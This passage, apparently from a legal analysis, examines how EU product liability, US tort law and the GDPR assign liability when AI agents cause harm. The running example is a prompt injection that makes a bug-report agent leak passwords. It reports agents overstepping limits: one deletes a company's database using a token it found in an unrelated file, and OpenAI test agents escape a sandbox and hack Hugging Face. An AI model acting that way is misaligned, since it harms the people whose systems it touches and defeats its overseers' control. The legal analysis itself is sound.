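Nobody in Crane's account would have had a claim even if the deletion of PocketOS's database had happened in Europe under the new rules and a court had found the agent defective. PocketOS is a company, and the data was professional. The same was true of the car rental businesses that depended on it. A customer who arrived to find no record of a booking suffered inconvenience and perhaps some expense, but the directive covers neither.

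A leak can still lead to covered damage. If a thief uses a leaked password to log in to a service and delete a customer's private photographs, the customer has lost private data. The thief's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the customer could claim after proving that a defect in the agent platform caused the loss. A leaked home address could also lead to an assault. The manufacturer would contest the causal link in both cases, and the claim would become harder with each further decision someone made between the leak and the damage.

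The directive is more likely to cover a failure of information-flow control's integrity rules than a failure of its confidentiality rules. An integrity failure is more likely to destroy something the directive protects, while a leak mostly causes harm that it excludes. A platform developer that sells only to businesses could therefore face few claims for leaks even if its software was clearly defective. The risk is greater for developers whose agents handle people's private files or control devices in their homes.

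### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national fault law

The remaining claims depend largely on contracts, data protection law and each country's fault law, which requires a claimant to prove that someone was careless. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

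Recent incidents involving agents have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. The parties that support the Commission's president were divided over AI liability rules in late October, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison suits an agent that wipes someone's photographs, but it does not help much with a leaked trade secret, because the product liability rules exclude that kind of loss for any product.

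National fault law can cover such a secret, but countries differ. French law makes a person liable for any damage their fault causes, which can include purely financial loss. Germany's main negligence provision protects specific interests, such as health and property, and usually does not cover purely financial loss. If a deployer carelessly labels `read_file` as public and the agent publishes another company's confidential plans, that company might have a negligence claim in France but not in Germany. In either country, if the deployer had agreed by contract to keep the plans secret, a claim for breach of contract would often be the company's best option.

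Without the AI Liability Directive, a company suing in negligence also cannot use the new disclosure rules or presumptions. It would have to use ordinary national procedure to find out whether the leak came from Microsoft's code, the deployer's label or the maintainer's approval, and then prove that the party responsible had been careless.

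## Product liability and negligence in the United States

American tort law also lets an injured outsider sue a company without having a contract with it, by claiming that a product was defective, that the company was careless, or both. These rules are mostly state law and differ in detail, but many courts draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. If the bug-report agent leaks a password, proving fault may be easier than getting compensation, because tort claims often exclude purely financial losses and most leaks cause only financial losses.

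### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack in it. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
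- A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

Only manufacturing defects are subject to full strict liability. Courts judge designs and warnings by what a reasonable maker would have done, which is close to a negligence standard. Some states are more favorable to claimants. In California, if a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

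Strict liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. Under the Restatement, this can include giving a product away to promote other sales, so Microsoft could not avoid strict liability merely because Agent Framework is free. The deployer of the bug-report agent is better off than it would be under EU law, which treats a company as the manufacturer of an agent it builds for its own use. American courts generally do not treat a business that only uses a product as its seller, so an injured customer would normally have to prove that the deployer was negligent.

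### Whether software is a product

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things if people distribute and use them similarly enough. Courts have used this definition to keep ideas out of product liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software might be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed for. That suggestion did not affect the outcome, but it describes an enforcement fault in FIDES well.

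More recent decisions have allowed some claims about a single piece of software and rejected others. When young users and their families sued social media companies over addiction, a California state judge ruled in October 2023 that the platforms were not products, but let negligence claims continue. A month later, the federal judge in the parallel litigation examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product liability claims continue, including claims over parental controls.

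*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied a similar distinction to a language model. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also let Garcia sue Google as the alleged maker of a component, which matters to any company that supplies the model for another company's agent. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

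A product claim about software can still fail because of Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss product claims against Meta and other companies on that basis, in a case over a mass shooting in Buffalo. Section 230 would probably not protect Microsoft if FIDES leaked passwords, because the claim would be about faulty code rather than someone else's words.

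Plaintiffs now often plead both strict liability and negligence in case a judge rejects one. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and inadequate warnings, each under both theories. According to Tech Justice Law, other cases about harm from ChatGPT have been proceeding together in San Francisco since February 2026.

A claim that FIDES failed to compare two labels fits the reasoning in *Garcia* well, because it concerns how the software works. It also doesn't seem to matter that AgentCore runs on AWS's computers, since Character.AI was an online service too. A claim over bad advice from the bug-report agent is closer to the one over the mushroom encyclopedia.

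### Enforcement faults

A factory mistake usually affects only some bottles, whereas a bug is normally in every copy of a program. Microsoft could therefore argue that a bug in FIDES is part of its design. The customer could reply that the documentation describes the intended design and the code departs from it. If a court agrees with the customer, the bug is a manufacturing defect, and it doesn't matter how carefully Microsoft tested the program. Otherwise, the customer has to identify a reasonable alternative design, which should be easy because the alternative is FIDES without the bug.

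The customer may not need to find the bug. The Restatement allows a court to infer a defect when a product fails in a way that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not explain the failure. That inference would be reasonable if the passwords got out even though the settings and labels were correct and nobody overrode a refusal.

The poisoned versions of Agent Framework also departed from Microsoft's intended design. But because an intruder made the change, a victim would probably have to sue Microsoft for negligence in how it protected its publishing process.

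### The default for unlabelled data

If the agent posts the passwords because nobody labelled the output of `read_file`, a customer might claim that FIDES's default of treating unlabelled output as public is a design defect. The customer would then have to propose an alternative design that would have prevented the leak. Treating unlabelled output as private would have prevented it, and this is feasible because FIDES already offers it as a setting. Microsoft's stricter default would not have prevented the leak, since it changes only the integrity label.

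A court would then weigh the harmless comments that a private default blocks against the leaks it prevents. Microsoft could argue that people switch protection off when refusals are frequent, which would leave everyone less safe. This is plausible, but Microsoft would need evidence of how deployers behave, and adding one missing label is not much work.

Microsoft could also compare the private setting to optional safety equipment. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus yard. The bus company had decided against buying reversing alarms because of the noise. New York's highest court held that a seller is not liable for leaving out an optional safety device if three conditions hold:

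- The buyer knows the product well and knows that the device is available.
- The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device in normal use.
- The buyer is able to weigh the risks for its own situation.

A deployer who read about the private setting and rejected it would resemble the bus company. A deployer who forgot to add a label made no such decision and may not have known the setting existed. The customer therefore has a good argument that the public default is defective, but the argument is weaker if the deployer knowingly kept that default.

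### Documented limitations as warnings

A warning has to reach the people who need it, describe the danger and convey how serious it is. Microsoft's documentation states the default, but its assurance that a forgotten label "fails closed rather than open" is true only for integrity. A programmer who read that assurance could reasonably conclude that forgetting to label `read_file` was safe. On this evidence, the warning looks inadequate. A single sentence could clearly warn that an agent may publish anything an unlabelled tool returns.

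Two of Microsoft's other cautions are too general to help much. The word "experimental" gives a deployer no reason to check a particular setting. "Approvals are coarse" describes a real limitation, but a reader might not infer that a maintainer could approve a leak by mistake.

The injured customer will never see any of these warnings. Courts often let a maker that supplies a product to professionals rely on those professionals to protect others, so Microsoft would usually need to warn only the deployer. The customer would also have to show that a better warning would have prevented the leak. Clearer documentation would not have helped a programmer who understood the default but forgot the label, though a message listing every unlabelled tool when the agent starts might have.

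Even an excellent warning would not settle the design claim. Under the Restatement, a maker must remove a risk by design, rather than just warn about it, if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. People forget what they read, so a warning about forgotten labels will always leave some risk.

### Forgotten labels and changed settings

Misuse that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen can defeat a product claim. Forgetting a label is foreseeable, as Microsoft's documentation shows. The mistake may still count as the deployer's negligence and reduce Microsoft's share of the damages.

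By contrast, a maker may not be liable when a customer deliberately alters its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the alteration, even though the maker knew what its customer was doing. A company that removed the label comparison from FIDES's code would be in the same position as the factory.

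The same reasoning may not cover a deployer who raises the cap on `post_comment` or leaves FIDES in its trial mode. Microsoft built both options into the product, and New York courts make an exception when a maker purposely designs a product to be usable without its safety feature. In a 1998 case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court also held that a maker may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard even if it is not liable for the removal. By that reasoning, Microsoft should warn deployers prominently that trial mode blocks nothing.

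If the maintainer approves sending the passwords, the customer's best claim is that the approval request was badly designed. Zhang's Agent libOS, in which a permission covers one exact message to one recipient, is useful evidence that a safer design exists. If the agent chooses a harmful action that the policy permits, FIDES has little to do with the harm, and the claim has to concern the model or how the deployer used it. A claimant who blames the model must show that an alternative would have behaved better in the same situation, which is much harder than showing that a different default was possible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, identifies model developers as the group for which the gaps in liability law are greatest.

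### Negligence

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether software is a product. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a type of harm the law compensates. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, thinks negligence may become the dominant claim over AI agents because it is so flexible.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of carelessness in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from a pier. It is careless to omit a precaution if

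B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the amount of the reduction. Suppose that checking every label costs the software project $3,000 and cuts the annual chance of a $400,000 leak from 2% to 0.5%. The check is worth

(0.02 − 0.005) × $400,000 = $6,000

a year, so omitting it would be careless. Juries rarely get figures this neat, but lawyers on both sides make the same comparison in words.

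According to Frankfurt Kurnit, courts may consider how carefully a company chose its AI vendor, tested the agent, monitored it, maintained human oversight and responded to incidents. The deployer of the bug-report agent would be vulnerable on several of these points. Using approval requests for an agent that reads strangers' messages looks careless given Microsoft's advice to block outright, although the deployer could reply that it had copied Microsoft's own example. The standard of care also changes as the industry learns, and conduct that seems reasonable now may be negligent in a few years. (Published technical standards can serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires.)

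If the maintainer is an employee who carelessly approved the passwords while doing their job, the employer is generally liable. The injured customer can therefore treat a bad approval as the deployer's negligence and doesn't need to sue the maintainer personally. A volunteer maintainer may not have an employer to pay the damages.

Defendants will also blame the attacker. A crime by someone else sometimes relieves the person who made it possible of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime was the reason to take precautions. FIDES is designed to guard against instructions planted by strangers, so neither Microsoft nor the deployer could easily argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

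Proving what caused the harm may be harder. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that human and machine contributions to an agent's work are so entangled that courts cannot reliably trace responsibility and should instead impose liability without fault. Their argument applies better to a model's choices than to enforcement faults and misconfigurations, because an expert with the right records can repeat the platform's checks.

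### The economic loss rule

The economic loss rule often bars tort claims for financial harm that does not result from injury or property damage. Damage to the defective product itself does not count as property damage under the rule.

The economic loss rule affects buyers first. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the companies operating four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines over damage to the turbines alone. The US Supreme Court rejected the claims because a business can protect itself against such losses by contract. CrowdStrike made the same argument against Delta under Georgia's version of the rule.

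The rule can also bar claims by strangers who had no chance to negotiate with the defendant. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover lost income in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The court was concerned that financial effects spread so widely that it could find no sensible place to limit liability.

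| Consequence of the agent's failure | Can the victim usually recover in tort? |
|---|---|
| The project pays for an investigation and replaces its passwords | No |
| A customer's confidential plans become public and its sales fall | No |
| A thief uses a leaked password to switch off a customer's cold store, and the food spoils | Yes, because the food is damaged property |
| The agent deletes the only copy of a user's work | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property |

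PocketOS's lost database belongs in the last row. The car rental businesses that depended on it would have more difficulty recovering damages, since much of their loss was disruption and extra work. Unlike the EU's directive, American rules do not exclude data just because someone used it professionally, but they do not clearly protect private data either.

There are exceptions. Fraud claims often survive the rule, and some courts allow negligence claims for financial loss when the defendant had a duty that did not come from a contract. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue a hospital network after thieves stole their personal data and filed false tax returns. It held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it. Courts in other states have refused to recognise a duty of this kind. (Privacy statutes give some victims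 a separate claim.)

### Comparative fault

When several parties contribute to a loss, most states ask the jury to assign each a percentage of the fault. Suppose the cold store loses $400,000 of food after the agent leaks the password. The jury blames Microsoft for the public default, the deployer for forgetting the label and never testing the agent, and the customer for ignoring a temperature alarm.

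| Party | Share of fault | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 40% | $160,000 |
| Microsoft | 25% | $100,000 |
| Attacker | 25% | $100,000 |
| Customer | 10% | $40,000 |

The customer cannot recover its own 10%, which leaves $360,000. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the customer gets $260,000 from Microsoft and the deployer, and loses the attacker's $100,000 share if nobody finds the attacker. In a state with joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $360,000 from either company, so if the deployer goes bankrupt, Microsoft pays all of it despite being only 25% at fault. California keeps joint liability for financial losses like this one, but many other states have limited or abolished it. States also differ on whether a jury may assign a share to a criminal who is not in court.

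A claimant's own share matters most when the deployer is the one suing. Imagine that the failure ruins $100,000 of the deployer's equipment and the jury finds the deployer 60% at fault. California would allow it to recover

$100,000 × (1 − 0.60) = $40,000

but most states would give it nothing, because its share is above half. In a few states, such as Virginia and Maryland, a negligence claim fails if the claimant was even slightly at fault. Any cap in the deployer's contract with the platform developer could reduce the award further.

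### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, also bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This wording covers the model provider, the deployer and the maintainer.

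To hold any defendant liable, the claimant must prove a defect, negligence or some other wrong. The defendant can argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. It can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

That last defence could let a defendant use part of the forbidden argument. Cursor could not defend itself against PocketOS by saying that the model decided on its own to delete the database, but it could argue from the same facts that nobody would have expected a model to search an unrelated file for a token and use it that way. This argument is about what Cursor should have expected, and it will get weaker over time because each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

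AB 316 changes little when the fault is in enforcement, since Microsoft would be unlikely to blame the model for a bug in ordinary code. It matters most when the policy permits a harmful action, because the model's decision is then the immediate cause of the harm.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence from Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced fare afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

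Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was reliable and another was not. The same reasoning would apply to a deployer that cites a disclaimer elsewhere after its agent gives harmful advice. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but this didn't defeat his claim because he had relied directly on what the airline told him. A user who follows the bug-report agent's advice can make that argument, but a customer whose records leak can't.

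The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind American courts, which have not settled how agency law applies to AI agents, according to Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants for employers, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Frankfurt Kurnit sees the ruling as a sign that vendors may be directly liable alongside the businesses that use their systems.

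### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in autumn 2026 concern agents that OpenAI was testing. In July, the agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The boundary that failed was meant to keep the agents away from the outside world, and no data-flow policy was involved.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first suit on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and cites AB 316 to stop the company from blaming the agents. It seeks a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages. OpenAI replied that the suit is "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

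LASST may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue, because it was not the victim. Hugging Face is not a party, and its chief executive has said he has no plans to sue. LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. To meet that requirement, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. This argument has some support, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

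California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing, which also counts as unfair competition, and of creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, and the state can sue over one without suffering a loss itself. Bonta wants a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

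The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found (statement quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, since OpenAI could expect a problem that every lab knows about.

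Neither case had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026. A final judgment could show what precautions a court expects from a company that gives agents access to powerful tools. It would not show how to divide a loss between a platform developer and a deployer, because OpenAI filled both roles.

### Intent in hacking law

As Paul Ohm indicated in his Senate testimony, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires intent. According to law firms that Independent Tribune cites, no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion that no human chose.

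In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the customers had. On 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its federal hacking claim. The case did not resolve the question of intent, because people had told the agent where to go and its access was plainly deliberate.

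LASST relies instead on California's own statute, which requires a person to act "knowingly". According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST argues that the agents knew what they were doing, and that OpenAI's staff either knew too or were wilfully blind. The first argument requires a court to treat an agent's apparent knowledge as the company's. AB 316 doesn't clearly help here, because it removes a defence but the claimant must still prove knowledge.

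For the bug-report agent, hacking law mainly applies to the attacker, who planted the instruction on purpose. If that instruction led the agent into another company's server, the deployer would not have intended the intrusion. The victim would have a better chance suing the deployer for negligence, if it could overcome the economic loss rule.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it could face large and unpredictable claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It adds that it is unclear who would be liable and how far its contracts would protect it. Companies disclose such risks partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning is not an admission of liability. But it suggests that a leading model provider does not expect its terms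 of use to shift every loss to its customers.

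## Compensation when personal data leaks

People whose data leaks can have a claim under data protection law even when product liability law excludes their loss. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to compensation if an infringement of its rules caused them damage. They need not have lost money or had a contract with the company responsible. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a customer's records, but usually not trade secrets or passwords that only connect one program to another. However, a thief who uses such a password to open a customer database gains access to personal data.

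### Controllers, processors and companies that are neither

A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Two organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers.

The deployer of the bug-report agent is a controller because it chose to give the agent access to files about its customers. A deployer that works for other businesses can also be a processor. Under the GDPR, for instance, PocketOS would probably be a processor for its clients' booking records, and each car rental business would be a controller.

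The platform developer's role depends on who runs the software. AWS runs AgentCore on its own servers, so it is normally a processor of the personal data passing through it. Microsoft publishes Agent Framework for others to run. If the deployer runs it on its own servers, Microsoft never handles the customers' data and is neither a controller nor a processor. The GDPR regulates data processing and only encourages software makers to design their products with data protection in mind.

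A model provider that receives the agent's conversations and returns answers is usually a processor too. If it keeps the conversations to train its own models, it is a controller for that use. A provider is neither a processor nor a controller if the deployer has downloaded the model and runs it privately.

Joint control can arise even when one party never sees the data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online shop's website included Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The EU's Court of Justice held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A deployer could be in the same position if it switches on a feature that sends customers' messages to the platform developer for the developer's own research.

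### Appropriate security

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to secure personal data with technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of potential harm to people. The article's examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of security measures.

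The main ruling on this duty is the Court of Justice of the EU's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21. In 2019, hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, and data on more than 6 million people appeared online. One of them claimed 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared someone might misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken all necessary precautions and could not be responsible for a crime by outsiders.

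The court held that a breach does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risks, not to eliminate all of them. But in a claim for compensation, the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The court reasoned that controllers have a stronger incentive to prevent breaches if they must justify their security afterwards, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its value if victims had to prove what went wrong inside someone else's systems.

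National courts must judge the measures in two stages. They first identify the risks of a breach and assess how likely and serious each one is, then decide whether the measures suited those risks. Courts do not always need an expert's report, and they cannot treat one as automatically sufficient.

### Relying on a vendor's advertised policy

A deployer cannot meet this burden just by pointing to a vendor's advertised policy. The Court of Justice of the EU requires national courts to examine what the measures contained, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice, not only how the controller intended to comply. AWS's phrase "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" is at most evidence that choosing AgentCore was sensible, since it does not describe the rules that this deployer wrote.

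The FIDES tests by Costa and colleagues help a deployer argue that information-flow control was a good choice given the state of the art, but here too the deployer has to show that its own labels fitted its own data. A list of every tool, its label and the reason for that label would be useful evidence, as would records of tests in which staff filed fake malicious issues. A deployer that chose approval requests would also have to justify departing from Microsoft's advice to block outright.

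Article 32 lets an organisation use an approved certification or code of conduct as one element of its proof. An advertisement has no such status. (What security certificates actually attest is a separate matter.)

When the vendor is a processor, the controller must also choose one that provides sufficient guarantees of security and have a contract with it. Checking AWS's documentation before choosing it is therefore part of the deployer's duty, but does not fulfill the deployer's other obligations.

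### Who must prove what

Article 82 of the GDPR makes a controller liable for damage from any processing that infringes the regulation. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either avoids liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

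| Question | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|
| Were the controller's security measures appropriate? | The controller |
| Did the claimant suffer damage? | The claimant |
| Did the infringement cause the damage? | The claimant |
| Was the defendant free of all responsibility for the event? | The defendant |

The ruling in C-340/21 puts the first burden on controllers and doesn't decide whether processors also bear it. An injured customer therefore has a procedural reason to sue the deployer rather than AWS.

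A third party's attack does not by itself establish the last defence. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, a controller remains responsible if it made the attack possible by failing in its own duties. It can still avoid liability by proving that this failure did not cause the damage. For example, the wrong label on `read_file` would not make the controller liable if the attacker got the customer's records through a different system.

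### What counts as damage

In the Bulgarian case, the court held that fear of misuse can be non-material damage even if nobody has yet misused the data, but that the national court must check whether the fear is well founded in the circumstances. A customer whose home address appeared in a public comment could probably meet this test more easily than one whose email address was already on their own website.

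In a later case, an employee of Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, made a mistake much like a careless approval, sending a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone who knew him. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled on 4 September 2025 that feelings such as worry or annoyance can be compensable damage if the claimant proves them and shows that the infringement caused them. Reed Smith's *ECJ tightens rules on GDPR injunctions and damages* adds that the controller's degree of fault does not affect the amount, because compensation is meant to repair the harm, not to punish. A deployer that overlooked one label would therefore owe a customer the same sum as one that ignored warnings for months, if the harm were the same. Their regulatory fines would differ, because regulators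 do take fault into account.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice sets a lower threshold for damage. On 11 November 2025 it repeated that mere loss of control over personal data is damage, in a case about music streaming users whose data appeared on the darknet, as Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports. DAC Beachcroft point out that the case did not depend on this rule, because someone had already misused the data.

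In *Brillen Rottler* (March 2026), the Court of Justice confirmed that mishandling a person's request for a copy of their own data can also lead to compensation. A deployer that refuses to tell customers what data it held on them after a leak may therefore face a second claim. But according to CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR*, the claimant must still establish an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. Merely alleging a fear of losing control of the data is not enough, according to the summary of the ruling in SCC Online's *Excessive Access Requests and Compensation for Non-Material Damage* (2026).

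Individual awards are often small. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook, the German court suggested that around €100 could be appropriate for loss of control alone. At that rate, a leak affecting 10,000 customers would cost

10,000 × €100 = €1,000,000

if all of them claimed, which few people do unless a lawyer or consumer group organises it. Much larger sums are possible. In October 2025 an EU court awarded €50,000 to a scientist after the EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release containing information about her. Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* cautions that different rules apply to EU bodies, which gives private companies strong arguments against using the award as a benchmark.

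### Liability for the whole damage

If a controller and a processor are both responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the victim for all of it. Whoever pays can recover the others' shares, under the *Remedies, liability and penalties* chapter. Suppose that AWS's Gateway failed to apply a rule, that the deployer had never tested the rule, and that customers suffered €200,000 of damage. They could collect everything from the deployer. If a court held AWS 70% responsible, the deployer could then claim

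0.70 × €200,000 = €140,000

from AWS. The GDPR does not specify whether a liability cap in their contract can reduce that second payment. If the deployer has used Microsoft's free toolkit on its own servers instead, it has nobody to share with under this rule, because Microsoft is neither a controller nor a processor.

### How the four failures fare under the GDPR

| Failure | Deployer | Platform developer |
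|---|---|---|
| Enforcement fault | Has a good defence if it tested and configured the platform properly | AWS may be liable as a processor, but Microsoft is not if it only supplied the software |
| Misconfiguration | Usually liable | Liable as a processor if the wrong setting was its own |
| Declassification | Usually liable for its employee's decision | Rarely liable |
| Permitted harmful action | Liable if the action itself infringed the GDPR | Rarely liable |

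An enforcement fault can leave the customer with no claim. If FIDES skips comparing the labels, a careful deployer may be able to prove that its security was appropriate despite the leak. Microsoft has no liability under Article 82, and the EU's product liability rules do not cover leaks. The customer might respond that the deployer itself made the agent's public comment, and that publishing someone's records without a lawful reason infringes the GDPR however good the security was. C-340/21 concerned outside hackers, so it does not settle that argument. On AgentCore, the customer could also sue AWS, since ignoring a rule against posting private files may both be inadequate security and go against the deployer's instructions.

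A deployer that forgets to label a tool is in a much worse position. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A deployer that connects an unlabelled tool to customer records and leaves FIDES's public default unchanged risks breaking this rule as well as Article 32. Article 25 applies only to controllers, so the deployer is responsible for the default even though Microsoft chose it.

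When the maintainer who approves the release is the deployer's employee, the deployer is normally liable. The maintainer acts under the deployer's authority and is not a separate controller, so Article 82 gives the customer no claim against the maintainer personally. In *juris* (2024), a German company argued that it was not liable for unwanted marketing because one of its staff had ignored instructions. The Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by blaming someone who acts under its authority.

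In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), however, the Court of Justice held that a mistaken disclosure by staff is not enough on its own to show that security measures were inappropriate. Shop employees had given one customer's paperwork to another customer and got it back within about half an hour. The court also ruled out compensation for fear of misuse if the recipient had clearly never looked at the data. The deployer could rely on the first holding if its approval requests displayed the full comment and it had trained the maintainer to check them. The second would rarely help, because strangers and automated programs can read a public comment within seconds.

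A harmful action that the policy permits can infringe the GDPR even when no confidential data leaks. Suppose the agent posts a public comment falsely accusing a contributor of planting the malicious issue. The policy allows the comment because it draws only on public material. But the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the contributor could claim compensation for the damage to their reputation.

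The GDPR also treats the loss or destruction of personal data as a breach, whether or not the data was for professional use. If the GDPR had applied to PocketOS's deletion, a court would have asked whether a three-month-old copy left the company adequately able to restore its records. Railway's later recovery of the data would have limited the damage but would not have settled whether the original backups were adequate.

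### Summaries shown only to authorised staff

It is unclear whether the Copilot incident of early 2026 was a personal data breach under the GDPR, which defines one as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Microsoft maintained that nobody had seen information they were not already allowed to see. If an employee reads a summary of an email they wrote themselves, no unauthorised person has learned anything, so there has probably been no personal data breach. A customer could argue that there was one because Copilot's own access to the labelled emails was unauthorised.

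Whether there was a breach matters mostly for reporting duties, because people can claim compensation for any infringement that causes them damage. A company's rule that Copilot must not process labelled emails is arguably an instruction to Microsoft as its processor. If so, Microsoft acted against that instruction and could be liable for any damage. But a person mentioned in one of those emails would have difficulty proving damage if only the email's author read the summary. The position changes if the summary reaches a colleague who had no right to see it, because that is an unauthorised disclosure even though the data never left the company.

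### The EU's digital reform package

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a controller must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to LexBlog (2025), the proposal would require a report only if the breach is likely to put people at high risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours.

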